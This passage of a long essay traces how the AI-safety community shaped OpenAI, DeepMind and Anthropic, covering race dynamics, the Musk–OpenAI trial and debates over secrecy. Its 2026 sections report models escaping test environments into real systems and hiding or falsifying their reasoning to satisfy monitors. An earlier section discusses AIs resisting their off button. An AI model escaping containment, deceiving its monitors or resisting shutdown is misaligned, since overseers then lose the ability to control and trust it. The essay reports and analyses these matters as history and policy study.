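That May, Altman wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, with a non-profit structure so that the technology would belong to the world. The email became public through the lawsuit.

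Altman's reasoning resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 case for a local strategy. Both men thought that universal restraint was hopeless and that a better group should therefore finish first. But Altman left out Yudkowsky's requirement that the group have a theory of Friendliness before it builds anything, and without it, anybody who trusts himself more than his rivals can make the same argument. Wei Dai had warned in 2011 that an announced attempt at AGI would provoke rivals. DeepMind's attempt did, though these rivals were themselves worried about safety.

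The founders' later emails show how personal the rivalry was. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In September 2017 his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded him, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." They said they shared this concern, but that Musk was now asking for so much control over OpenAI that he could become a dictator himself.

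In terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI's enmity towards DeepMind was high from the beginning. Yudkowsky similarly complained in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had destroyed a budding spirit of cooperation and turned the question into who would get AGI. He was not a neutral observer, and the cooperation he remembered had produced one meeting of an ethics board. But before December 2015, no other well-funded laboratory had announced that it was trying to build AGI ahead of DeepMind.

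### The retreat from openness

Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that Musk's lawyers showed the jury OpenAI's 2015 founding charter, which promised "open source technology for the public benefit". The full sentence includes the qualifier "when applicable", and the founders were already discussing when the promise would no longer apply.

On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever emailed the other founders about an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, a prominent LessWrong writer. Alexander had asked whether AI should be open at all, since an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware could use whatever was published. Sutskever agreed, and concluded that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it would be fine to keep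 the science private, although sharing it was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

The LessWrong objection to open AGI had therefore reached the founders, who accepted it but kept advertising openness while that openness attracted staff. Researchers who joined OpenAI because they believed in open science could not have known this. At the trial, Musk testified that the "open" in the company's name stood for "open source" (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*).

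OpenAI then did roughly what Sutskever had described. In its 2018 charter, it warned that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce propaganda. It released the full version nine months later, after seeing little misuse. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the model. When it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it would not disclose the model's size, training data or design, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that month that the early policy of sharing had simply been wrong.

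Safety and profit both gave AGI companies reason to keep their research secret in these years, so the secrecy is poor evidence of either motive. A case where the two conflicted would be better evidence. They would conflict if OpenAI had to keep the promise in its charter to stop competing with a careful project with good values, and help it, if that project came close to AGI first, though OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies.

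### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring that had turned OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legally stated public purpose. The jury found in less than two hours that he had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims on 18 May. Neither ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (The Free Press Journal, *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). Musk said he would appeal.

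The evidence also reflected poorly on Musk. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had agreed by 2018 that it would probably need a profit-making arm to attract enough investment, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Musk said he had accepted the idea on condition that the commercial part stayed subordinate. AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports the judge's remark that he too was building an AI company "despite these risks". He had registered that company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

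Musk has since admitted part of the critics' case. In July 2026 he told *The Economist*'s editor that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He competes with both companies, so he has reason to regret them, but the admission also reflects badly on his own judgement.

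The trial was more informative about whether a company's internal safeguards work. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman once told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board that reviews models' safety before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Altman denied being dishonest in general when Musk's lawyers questioned him.

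OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four who voted to dismiss him had ties to effective altruism. The founders had given a non-profit board legal control of the company so that people who put safety first could overrule people with money at stake. But nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which also sided with Altman. Within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

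### From the 2011 conversation to Anthropic

In the May 2011 telephone call, Amodei suggested that within a few years Google, Facebook or a similar company might produce insights that changed how everyone saw intelligent systems. Tallinn thought this unlikely except at Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. Both had a point. A neuroscientist's start-up became a leading laboratory, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

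Amodei left academic biophysics for industry and was at Google by 2016, when he, Steinhardt and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper followed Steinhardt's advice to start with problems that researchers already recognised, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it not to, or one that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. It became one of the most cited papers in the field, which was good evidence for Amodei's side of the 2013 argument about academics.

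He moved to OpenAI the same year and worked on a technique that shows how hard it is to separate safety from progress. Programmers often can't write down exactly what they want from an AI, so Amodei, Paul Christiano, Legg and others had people watch pairs of short video clips of the AI's behavior and choose the better one. A second program learned to predict these choices and rewarded the AI for behavior it predicted people would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

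"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was a joint safety project of OpenAI and DeepMind, the sort of cooperation that advocates of persuasion had wanted. It described how to train an AI system by having people choose between examples of its behavior. In 2022 OpenAI used this method to make its language models follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, depended on the same method. The safety research had made AI more obedient, which customers also wanted.

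Amodei's other work at OpenAI more clearly sped AGI companies up. He helped to lead the teams that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and in January 2020 he and several colleagues published measurements of how language models improve with size. The models' prediction error fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, used efficiently. Ten times the computing therefore cut the error by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). This small gain recurred with each tenfold increase over many orders of magnitude, so any company with enough money could use the published results to estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it.

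Late in 2020 Amodei and a group of colleagues left to found Anthropic, in part because they didn't think OpenAI was focused enough on safety, according to Semafor. Tallinn led its first funding round, of $124 million. He welcomed the new company's concern for safety, but also said of it that "this is proliferation". He arranged for Muehlhauser to join its board rather than take a seat himself. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or have a financial reason to think well of them.

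Anthropic showed some restraint early on. It had a version of its chatbot, Claude, well before it released one, but held it back over safety concerns. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the AI boom started anyway. Anthropic's decision delayed its own product by some months and did not measurably delay the industry, though an earlier release might have started the boom sooner.

According to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), Tallinn thought things had gone very well with one exception, and he counted it as progress that people could discuss AI safety in public without being ostracised. By April 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded had not signed the letter asking for a pause. He still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious of them, but he wasn't sure anybody should be doing what it did, and he now wanted governments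 to cap the computing power companies could use for training.

### Whether the race needed the community

Altman made the best-known statement of the critics' claim in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when few would consider AGI, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

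Altman was teasing a man who thinks AGI will kill everyone, and he had an interest in presenting his company as the product of its critics' ideas. But he has first-hand knowledge of the decision to start OpenAI, and his 2015 posts and emails support him. He isn't especially well placed to judge how much Yudkowsky contributed compared with others. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, which had nothing to do with LessWrong, started the boom in neural networks in 2012, and Google already had a team working on very large ones.

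Early money was the hardest to replace. DeepMind might not have existed without Thiel's £1.4 million. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years from 2017, mainly to gain influence over it, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. That was a substantial gift to a non-profit, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. By 2021, prominent AI researchers could raise as much as they wanted, so Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have found other backers without him. He has accepted that the criticism is fairer against a policy of making such investments than against a single one, because each of many investors can truthfully say that somebody else would have provided the money.

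DeepMind's founders had their own ambitions. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* describes Demis Hassabis as wanting to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. A LessWrong *Book review* notes that he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy on whom humanity's fate depends in a science-fiction novel. Hassabis would probably have tried to build AGI even if he had never heard of Yudkowsky, though perhaps later and with less money.

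OpenAI's motive is harder to explain without the community. Musk and Altman had plenty of other things to do, but they started an AGI laboratory because they believed that the first AGI could decide humanity's future and that the wrong people were ahead. These were the community's ideas, even if Musk had also heard them from Hassabis.

The critics therefore need to show that without OpenAI, nobody else would have scaled up language models as fast. There is some evidence for this. Google had invented the transformer and built capable chatbots by 2021, but it didn't release them, and its executives treated chatbots as an emergency only after ChatGPT came out. One detailed critique of Anthropic's founders estimates that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, but this is a guess, and an Anthropic employee has disputed many of the critique's factual claims. Nobody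 can tell from the record how long others would have taken, but a delay of a decade is implausible because Google already had working chatbots.

How much harm it does to speed up AGI depends on how people would have used the extra time. Suppose that contact with the companies brought AGI forward by three years, and that safety research would have lowered the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points in each of those years. The contact then raised the chance of disaster by 6 points, and the companies' safety teams and cautious leaders have to lower it by more than 6 points for the contact to have reduced the risk overall. If each year of research would have lowered it by only half a point, they have to lower it by more than 1.5 points.

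People who expect to solve the problem with theory, as MIRI did, place a high value on each lost year, while those who think researchers learn mostly by studying real systems see little value in years before such systems existed. One defender of the companies also argued that progress would have been faster after a later start, because chips would have been cheaper and developers could have scaled up all at once. Critics replied that the boom paid for many of those chips, since Nvidia and its suppliers expanded enormously after ChatGPT. If so, less hardware would have been available for a later start than the defender assumed.

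### What the companies got from the contact

Defenders of contact with the AGI companies have to show that the companies are safer than ordinary businesses under ordinary pressure would have been. Precautions that an ordinary business would also have taken don't count as evidence. For example, when Microsoft's chatbot threatened users and professed love to them in February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days because the publicity was bad.

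Research that no customer asked for is better evidence, and DeepMind, a leading AGI company, paid for some. In 2016 Armstrong, who had wanted tools to offer developers, and DeepMind's Laurent Orseau published a paper on AIs that people can interrupt. An AI that learns from rewards may come to resist its off button if being switched off reduces its rewards. Orseau and Armstrong proved that under certain conditions one common learning method, Q-learning, has no such tendency in the long run, and they showed how to modify another method to remove it. The paper was a modest answer to the button problem that Yudkowsky had put to Steinhardt in 2013, and it didn't cover an AI that plans ahead and understands what the button is for.

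The leaders also admit the danger. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meta had much less contact with the community, and Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed that risk as nonsense. This comparison favours the defenders, but the founders' reasons for seeking contact, rather than the contact itself, could explain the difference.

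The companies have given up little by admitting the danger, and safety teams have depended on their employers' goodwill. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team for controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team the following May, after both of the team's leaders left. The people OpenAI dismissed in 2026 included some who had been trying to keep AI systems' reasoning visible.

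Defenders also argue that if worried researchers stay away, the companies will hire people who worry less, an objection already raised against Fox's pledge in 2013. This argument persuaded many people. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, left for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, and Karnofsky had joined the company earlier that year. Their presence may well make Anthropic more careful, but it also means that fewer of the people best able to criticise the company are independent of it.

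### Restraint in 2026

By 2026 the companies' leaders were asking for precautions that would slow their work, though they mostly asked governments to impose them. Hassabis feared a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called for regulation that could keep up with them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported it.

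In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei then announced that Anthropic had unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

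The 42-day training delay is a real sacrifice, one that an AGI company probably wouldn't have accepted if its leaders thought the danger imaginary. But its effect on the danger is much smaller than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or between 5 and 7 per cent of the 42 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and the announcement doesn't bind anyone else, so most of the work that leads to the next generation of AI goes on as before.

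The estimate comes from a model of a process that nobody understands well, and the true figure could be several times larger. But even a two-week delay would be short by comparison, since critics think OpenAI brought language models forward by years. The six weeks may have a larger effect if Anthropic uses them to improve its security enough to prevent a theft of the model, or if other companies follow.

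Amodei is trying to make his rivals follow suit through legislation. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to help build the next. Anthropic's own experiment covers 14 days, so Amodei would accept a wait at least four times as long if it applied to his rivals too. Advocates of persuasion had mostly pictured a developer who didn't understand the danger, but Amodei has understood the argument since at least 2011. Competition, some of which he created, now holds him back from slowing down.

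David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit it and burden its competitors, according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Anthropic's critics in the community suspected something similar, because the company had lobbied in 2024 to weaken a California bill that would have let the state act before a disaster. The new proposals are stricter than that bill, and a government power to block training would apply equally to Anthropic. But Amodei still opposes a general pause, which Yudkowsky and Tallinn now think is necessary.

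## Whether AGI work can be kept secret, and whether secrecy made it safer

Amodei wants evaluators inside AI laboratories because people outside can't tell how capable or dangerous the newest systems are. Everybody knows that these laboratories exist, whereas some LessWrong members had feared that nobody would hear of a project until it switched on its AGI. A project may be able to hide its capabilities or risks even if it can't hide its existence or methods. Secrecy could prevent a disaster by keeping a design from thieves, or cause one by keeping regulators from learning about a known danger.

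### Whether a small group could build it unnoticed

In the November 2009 thread *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, one LessWrong member asked Yudkowsky what AGI researchers were doing about spies. The member suggested that a government might notice the researchers after a few breakthroughs, steal their code when it was nearly finished, and run it without waiting for anyone to make it Friendly.

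One commenter answered that powerful organisations don't notice a discovery just because it is close. Copying a human brain into a computer would take a huge engineering project that people would notice, even after scientists knew how to do it. But AGI, this commenter thought, would need only the scientific discovery, so a few people with the right idea might finish before anyone was watching. Another thought that fearing the theft of one's ideas was typical of cranks, and that the institute was much more likely to be slow than to have its ideas stolen. Someone who worked in computer security replied that criminals and foreign governments broke into American companies every day.

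The member who had raised the question objected that people couldn't call AGI the most powerful technology and also expect nobody powerful to take an interest. The objection seems right about the last stage of a project, when there is something impressive to steal, but less convincing about the years before, when an official would have had no way to tell the institute from any other small group making large claims.

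In another discussion, a member offered the Manhattan Project as proof that secret research can succeed without outside criticism. Someone replied that the project employed so much of the West's physics talent, and let its scientists argue so freely among themselves, that it hardly needed outside reviewers, but that a small AI group would need them. The project had also leaked, and the same person thought the chance of a leak rises very quickly once more than a handful of people know a secret.

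Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, gives a rough idea of how the risk of a leak grows with a project's size. Historians have identified four people there who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. If about 4,000 people worked at the laboratory for two years, that is one spy for every 2,000 person-years. At that rate, a team of ten working for ten years would have about a 5 per cent chance of a leak, while a company of 4,000 would average two leaks a year. The rate may be too low, since it counts only identified spies. It may also be too high for a company today, because many wartime spies were convinced communists who wanted to help an ally. One LessWrong member thought the comparison still held, since people working on a secret AI might develop qualms of their own.

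Whether AGI work can be kept secret depends a lot on how many people it takes. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* blames fiction for the idea that one brilliant scientist can do everything. The philosopher Saul Kripke often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atomic bomb, but the bomb took more than 100,000 people, and physicists still had a good deal of basic science to do after Einstein published E = mc².

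In the 2009 thread, a critic also told Yudkowsky that the institute couldn't afford the computers for a human-level AI. Yudkowsky answered only that this showed an "utter difference of working assumptions". He expected AGI to come from understanding intelligence rather than from enormous computers. Another reader roughly estimated that if a $1.3 million supercomputer could simulate 10,000 neurons, simulating a brain of 100 billion neurons would take ten million such machines and cost $13 trillion.

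The actual cost has so far been much lower than that, but still far more than a small charity could afford. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, and OpenAI credited more than 250 people with work on GPT-4, which Altman said had cost more than $100 million. That is about 200 times what the institute spent in a year around 2011. So a few people could have the insight, but turning it into a powerful system took hundreds of people and a great deal of money.

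### Two attempts to count the projects

In 2017, Seth Baum, who directs the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, tried to find every active AGI project. He searched earlier reviews, the proceedings of AGI conferences, the wider research literature and the internet. For each project he recorded what kind of institution ran it, its country, size and goals, whether it published its code, whether it had military connections, and how much it worked on safety.

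*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 45 projects in 30 countries. Universities and companies ran most of them, and most published open-source code. The largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, which Henry Markram had started in Europe to simulate the brain. Baum found military connections for only a few, mainly academic groups that took research money from the armed forces. One belonged to Singapore's defence research laboratories, but even its researchers had published papers about their design.

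McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the search in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries. Again, few had identifiable military connections. Part of the increase came from projects the first search had missed, which suggests that even projects that weren't secret were easy to overlook.

Both surveys relied on openly published information, so they are good evidence about openness among projects that people can find but almost no evidence about hidden ones. Baum would have counted the same 45 projects even if the National Security Agency had been running a secret one. A project with secret military funding would also have looked civilian. And the surveys could miss a team that did relevant work without describing its goal as AGI, as a list of companies that described their goal that way would have in 2012.

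Repeated surveys might still reveal a project that stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. This kept the physicists' methods secret, but Flyorov guessed from it that a bomb project existed and wrote to Stalin.

Secrecy can also make people believe in a project that doesn't exist. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, but fear of a German bomb continued to drive the American one. If the Allies had known about the decision, some scientists might have left, as Rotblat did once he learned of it. A government that can't rule out a secret Chinese or American AGI project may hurry in the same way, even if there isn't one.

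### Data centres and what they show

Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to put them in, and as much electricity as a city uses, so chip makers, power companies and planning officials all learn something about the project. Epoch AI keeps a public record of the largest AI data centres, compiled partly from satellite images and building permits. Commenters in 2009 expected that only copying a brain would require large-scale engineering, but AI turned out to require it too.

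A data centre reveals very little about the software inside. The same chips can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next. The finished model is a file, and its makers can test it without telling anyone. An outsider who knew how much computing a company had used to train a model could estimate roughly how good it was, but wouldn't know whether it could hack a bank or had tried to deceive the people testing it.

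Better methods also reduce the hardware a project needs. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its model V3 on 2,048 chips, and that the final training run had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Most Americans first heard of DeepSeek the following month, when its next model set off a sharp fall in technology shares, although the company had been publishing its research all along.

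The nearest modern equivalent to the Singularity Institute's original plan is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. It said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. It raised about $3 billion in its first year and disclosed almost nothing about its methods or results. Nobody can raise that much money unnoticed, but the company didn't have to tell the public how it was using the money.

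### MIRI's experiment with secrecy

In November 2018, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". A result would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. This was stricter than the case-by-case policy Muehlhauser had described five years earlier, because publication now required a justification.

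Only some of Soares's reasons concerned danger. MIRI was trying to find clear ways to think about subjects that people could so far discuss only vaguely, such as what it means for a system to pursue a goal. He thought progress on this might also help people build more powerful AI, and that researchers would think less freely if they had to worry about that before telling a colleague an idea. Under the new policy, they could put off that worry until somebody proposed to publish. Soares also thought MIRI was in a hurry, and that explaining half-finished ideas to a wide audience took time away from having better ones. He accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit people and collaborate with other groups.

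Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left MIRI in 2017, gave a much less appealing picture in a 2021 LessWrong post. She wrote that many of her colleagues had worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to go to an executive instead, who would put people with similar projects in touch. She also felt pressure to accept that AGI was coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract.

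One reader replied that such rules are normal in military and intelligence work, where people may be unable to admit that a project exists, even to others in the same small team. Taylor answered that the rule about questions hid only who had a secret project. She said MIRI could have let people say they had one without describing it, which would have revealed almost nothing about AI, so she suspected the rule served to isolate people from one another. Another reader suggested that researchers might have preferred keeping quiet to working out each time how much they could say, but Taylor said the policy was compulsory.

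A large agency has a good reason for such a rule, because knowing who has a secret helps a spy decide whom to approach. That was a poor reason at MIRI, because it was so small that a spy could have approached everyone. Taylor's account is one person's and describes the period before the 2018 announcement, but the readers who defended the secrecy hadn't seen how MIRI applied it. If she is right, the secrecy in 2017 restricted the free discussion among colleagues that Soares later gave as a reason for secrecy.

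MIRI reported in December 2020 that the new research had largely failed, and that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it the institute's main effort. Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI $7.7 million that spring despite the secrecy. There is little reason to think secrecy caused the failure, since most attempts at very hard problems fail. But MIRI published neither the ideas nor a detailed account of what went wrong, so other researchers couldn't learn which approaches to avoid, and nobody can say whether an outside critic would have found the problems in 2018.

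The benefits of MIRI's secrecy are just as hard to find. AI companies made their progress in those years mostly by training larger neural networks, and there is no sign that the research MIRI withheld would have helped them.

### Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project

In November 2017, while this research was getting under way, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good AGI project would look like. His answer appeared publicly in 2022. Yudkowsky, in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, wrote that there were no such projects to join, and that one would need:

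- trustworthy people with both legal and practical control of the AI
- "research closure", the ability to keep code and ideas within a trusted part of the organisation
- security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence agency from taking the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year
- a credible commitment to the common good
- staff who expect the AI's goals to be extremely hard to get right, under a technical leader who can invent new ways of doing so
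- enough money, talent and computing power to stay at least a year ahead of less careful projects

Yudkowsky described several levels for each requirement. At the lowest level of security, strangers can't wander through the building. At the next, somebody's little brother can't steal the code. He considered security adequate only if a major government couldn't take the code unnoticed without unusual effort. The project would have to screen its staff as strictly as a government does, and run the AGI in a guarded room with no connection to outside networks. Its technical leaders would also have a way to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decided to give the AI away.

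He was this strict because of how he expected the project to end. He expected a period of at least a year in which the AGI was already powerful but its builders couldn't yet use it safely to stop other people from destroying the world. Anyone who obtained the code during that period could remove its safeguards, run it at full power and cause the disaster immediately. He thought leaked ideas would be almost as bad, because a careless team could use them to build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. He also warned that a careful project that merged with a leaky one would become leaky too.

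If that dangerous year is real, the case for tight security is very strong. But other people would still have to judge whether the project met the standard. Outsiders could inspect its physical security, but they would find it much harder to assess the quality of its safety work, because the project would keep that work secret and, in Yudkowsky's view, people without deep insight couldn't recognise it in others. He wrote that, as things stood, a project's chances of acquiring such insight would essentially depend on trusting him or Soares, with a partial exception for Paul Christiano. So the document has no good answer to who would check the work, which Wei Dai and Karnofsky had asked years earlier.

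The leading companies of 2026 don't meet Yudkowsky's standard for an adequate project. He wanted a two-year lead, but open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by months. Security has also been weaker than he wanted, and fear of theft no longer seems like the sign of a crank. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. Earlier in 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI computing while secretly working with Chinese companies.

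Yudkowsky thought military-grade security would be better still, but only governments could provide it, and he didn't trust any of them to command the project.

### The gap between having a capability and announcing it

Kokotajlo worried about a different kind of secrecy, inside a well-known company. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* estimates that companies typically announce a leading capability three to nine months after it first exists. This was a guess, but it fits the best-known case, GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and announced seven months later. If open-weight models trail released models by about four months, they trail the companies' internal models by roughly seven to thirteen months.

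Kokotajlo expected the gap to widen as AGI approached, because a company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. In 2018 Google employees exposed two controversial projects, a censored search engine for China and an AI contract with the Pentagon, but a company whose AI does much of the research needs fewer people and can confine the secret to a smaller group. A few dozen people might be responsible for finding out whether the AI was safe, and an equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously.

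He thought the company would probably tell the White House about the project. If it didn't, a whistleblower might persuade the President to shut the project down. But if the President already knew and had helped to protect the project from China, he would be more likely to treat the whistleblower as a traitor. This is speculative, but it is a weakness in any plan that relies on insiders to report a secret project to the government.

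Kokotajlo once favoured closed development because he feared that announcements would make rivals hurry. He changed his mind because he concluded that they were already going about as fast as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying anyway. Stalin knew more about the secret Manhattan Project than most members of Congress did. A company that imitated the project's secrecy would mainly be hiding its AI from the public in its own country.

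### Unreleased models in 2026

Events in 2026 support part of this. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that summer, within about a week of each other, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. The public learned of these serious failures from the companies themselves, but only after the models had reached other people's computers.

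In August Anthropic described Model 2, a model it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company found it noticeably better than its best released model at many internal tasks and used it heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It was also less confident in this estimate than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

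Anthropic was much more open than Kokotajlo had feared. It disclosed that the model existed, roughly what it could do, and some of the company's own doubts, but outsiders couldn't check any of this. Even Anthropic had partly lost the ability to measure what it was hiding or disclosing, and no reporting rule can make a company publish information it doesn't have.

OpenAI instead slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model was critically dangerous as a hacking tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the beginning of September it had concluded that Astra was that dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that it planned to release the model widely but to restrict its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Such a delay keeps a dangerous ability from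 criminals for a while, but the developer can still use the model to build the next one, so the delay can also widen the gap that worried Kokotajlo.

Companies can also understate a risk without hiding it altogether. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

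The fullest account of what insiders believed came in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These sources said both companies had models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and many employees no longer thought such models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

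OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility covered training and its own use of its models. It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and cited its delay in pretraining a recent model.

The report can't show how common these views were, because its sources were anonymous and frightened people have more reason to talk to a journalist than others do. Its account of what the models did is more credible, because the companies had already admitted that models had escaped from tests. The companies had also shown how capable their unreleased models were. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Companies have a commercial reason to advertise a proof like that but not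 an AI that lies to its monitors, so outsiders will tend to hear about capabilities before risks. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, said that Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

### Keeping thieves out and letting critics in

Some of the people Mills interviewed wanted the companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and sell only products built with them. This would help greatly against misuse and theft, because criminals couldn't download the models or query them freely, and the companies could more easily limit how many people and computers had access to the weights.

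A model that stays inside the company can still do harm there, by escaping from a test or sabotaging the research it is helping with. Security against outsiders does not protect a company from its own mistakes about its model, and outside critics are useful mainly for finding such mistakes. If each team that examined a model had an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing a hidden flaw, the chance that at least one team noticed it would be 27 per cent with three internal teams (1 − 0.9³) and 96 per cent with thirty teams. The teams' chances aren't independent, because a model that can write a convincing false explanation of its behaviour may fool all of them in the same way. Adding teams therefore helps less than this calculation suggests, though outsiders with different methods help more than additional staff who use the company's methods.

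The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that secrecy also makes an organisation worse at correcting itself. People in a closed project who disagree with their superiors can't call on outside experts, so whoever has more power wins the argument, and mistakes that powerful people favour go uncorrected. He thought secrecy could work for a short time, while the staff still had the habits of open science, which would explain why the Manhattan Project succeeded.

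Kantrowitz's argument is open to reasonable objections. The National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades, and probably discovered a powerful method of breaking ciphers years before academics published it. Private companies also develop most of their products in secret without collapsing. But customers and competitors find many of a product's mistakes once it is on sale. A model that never leaves the company doesn't get that test, so the argument applies more strongly to it than to an ordinary product under development.

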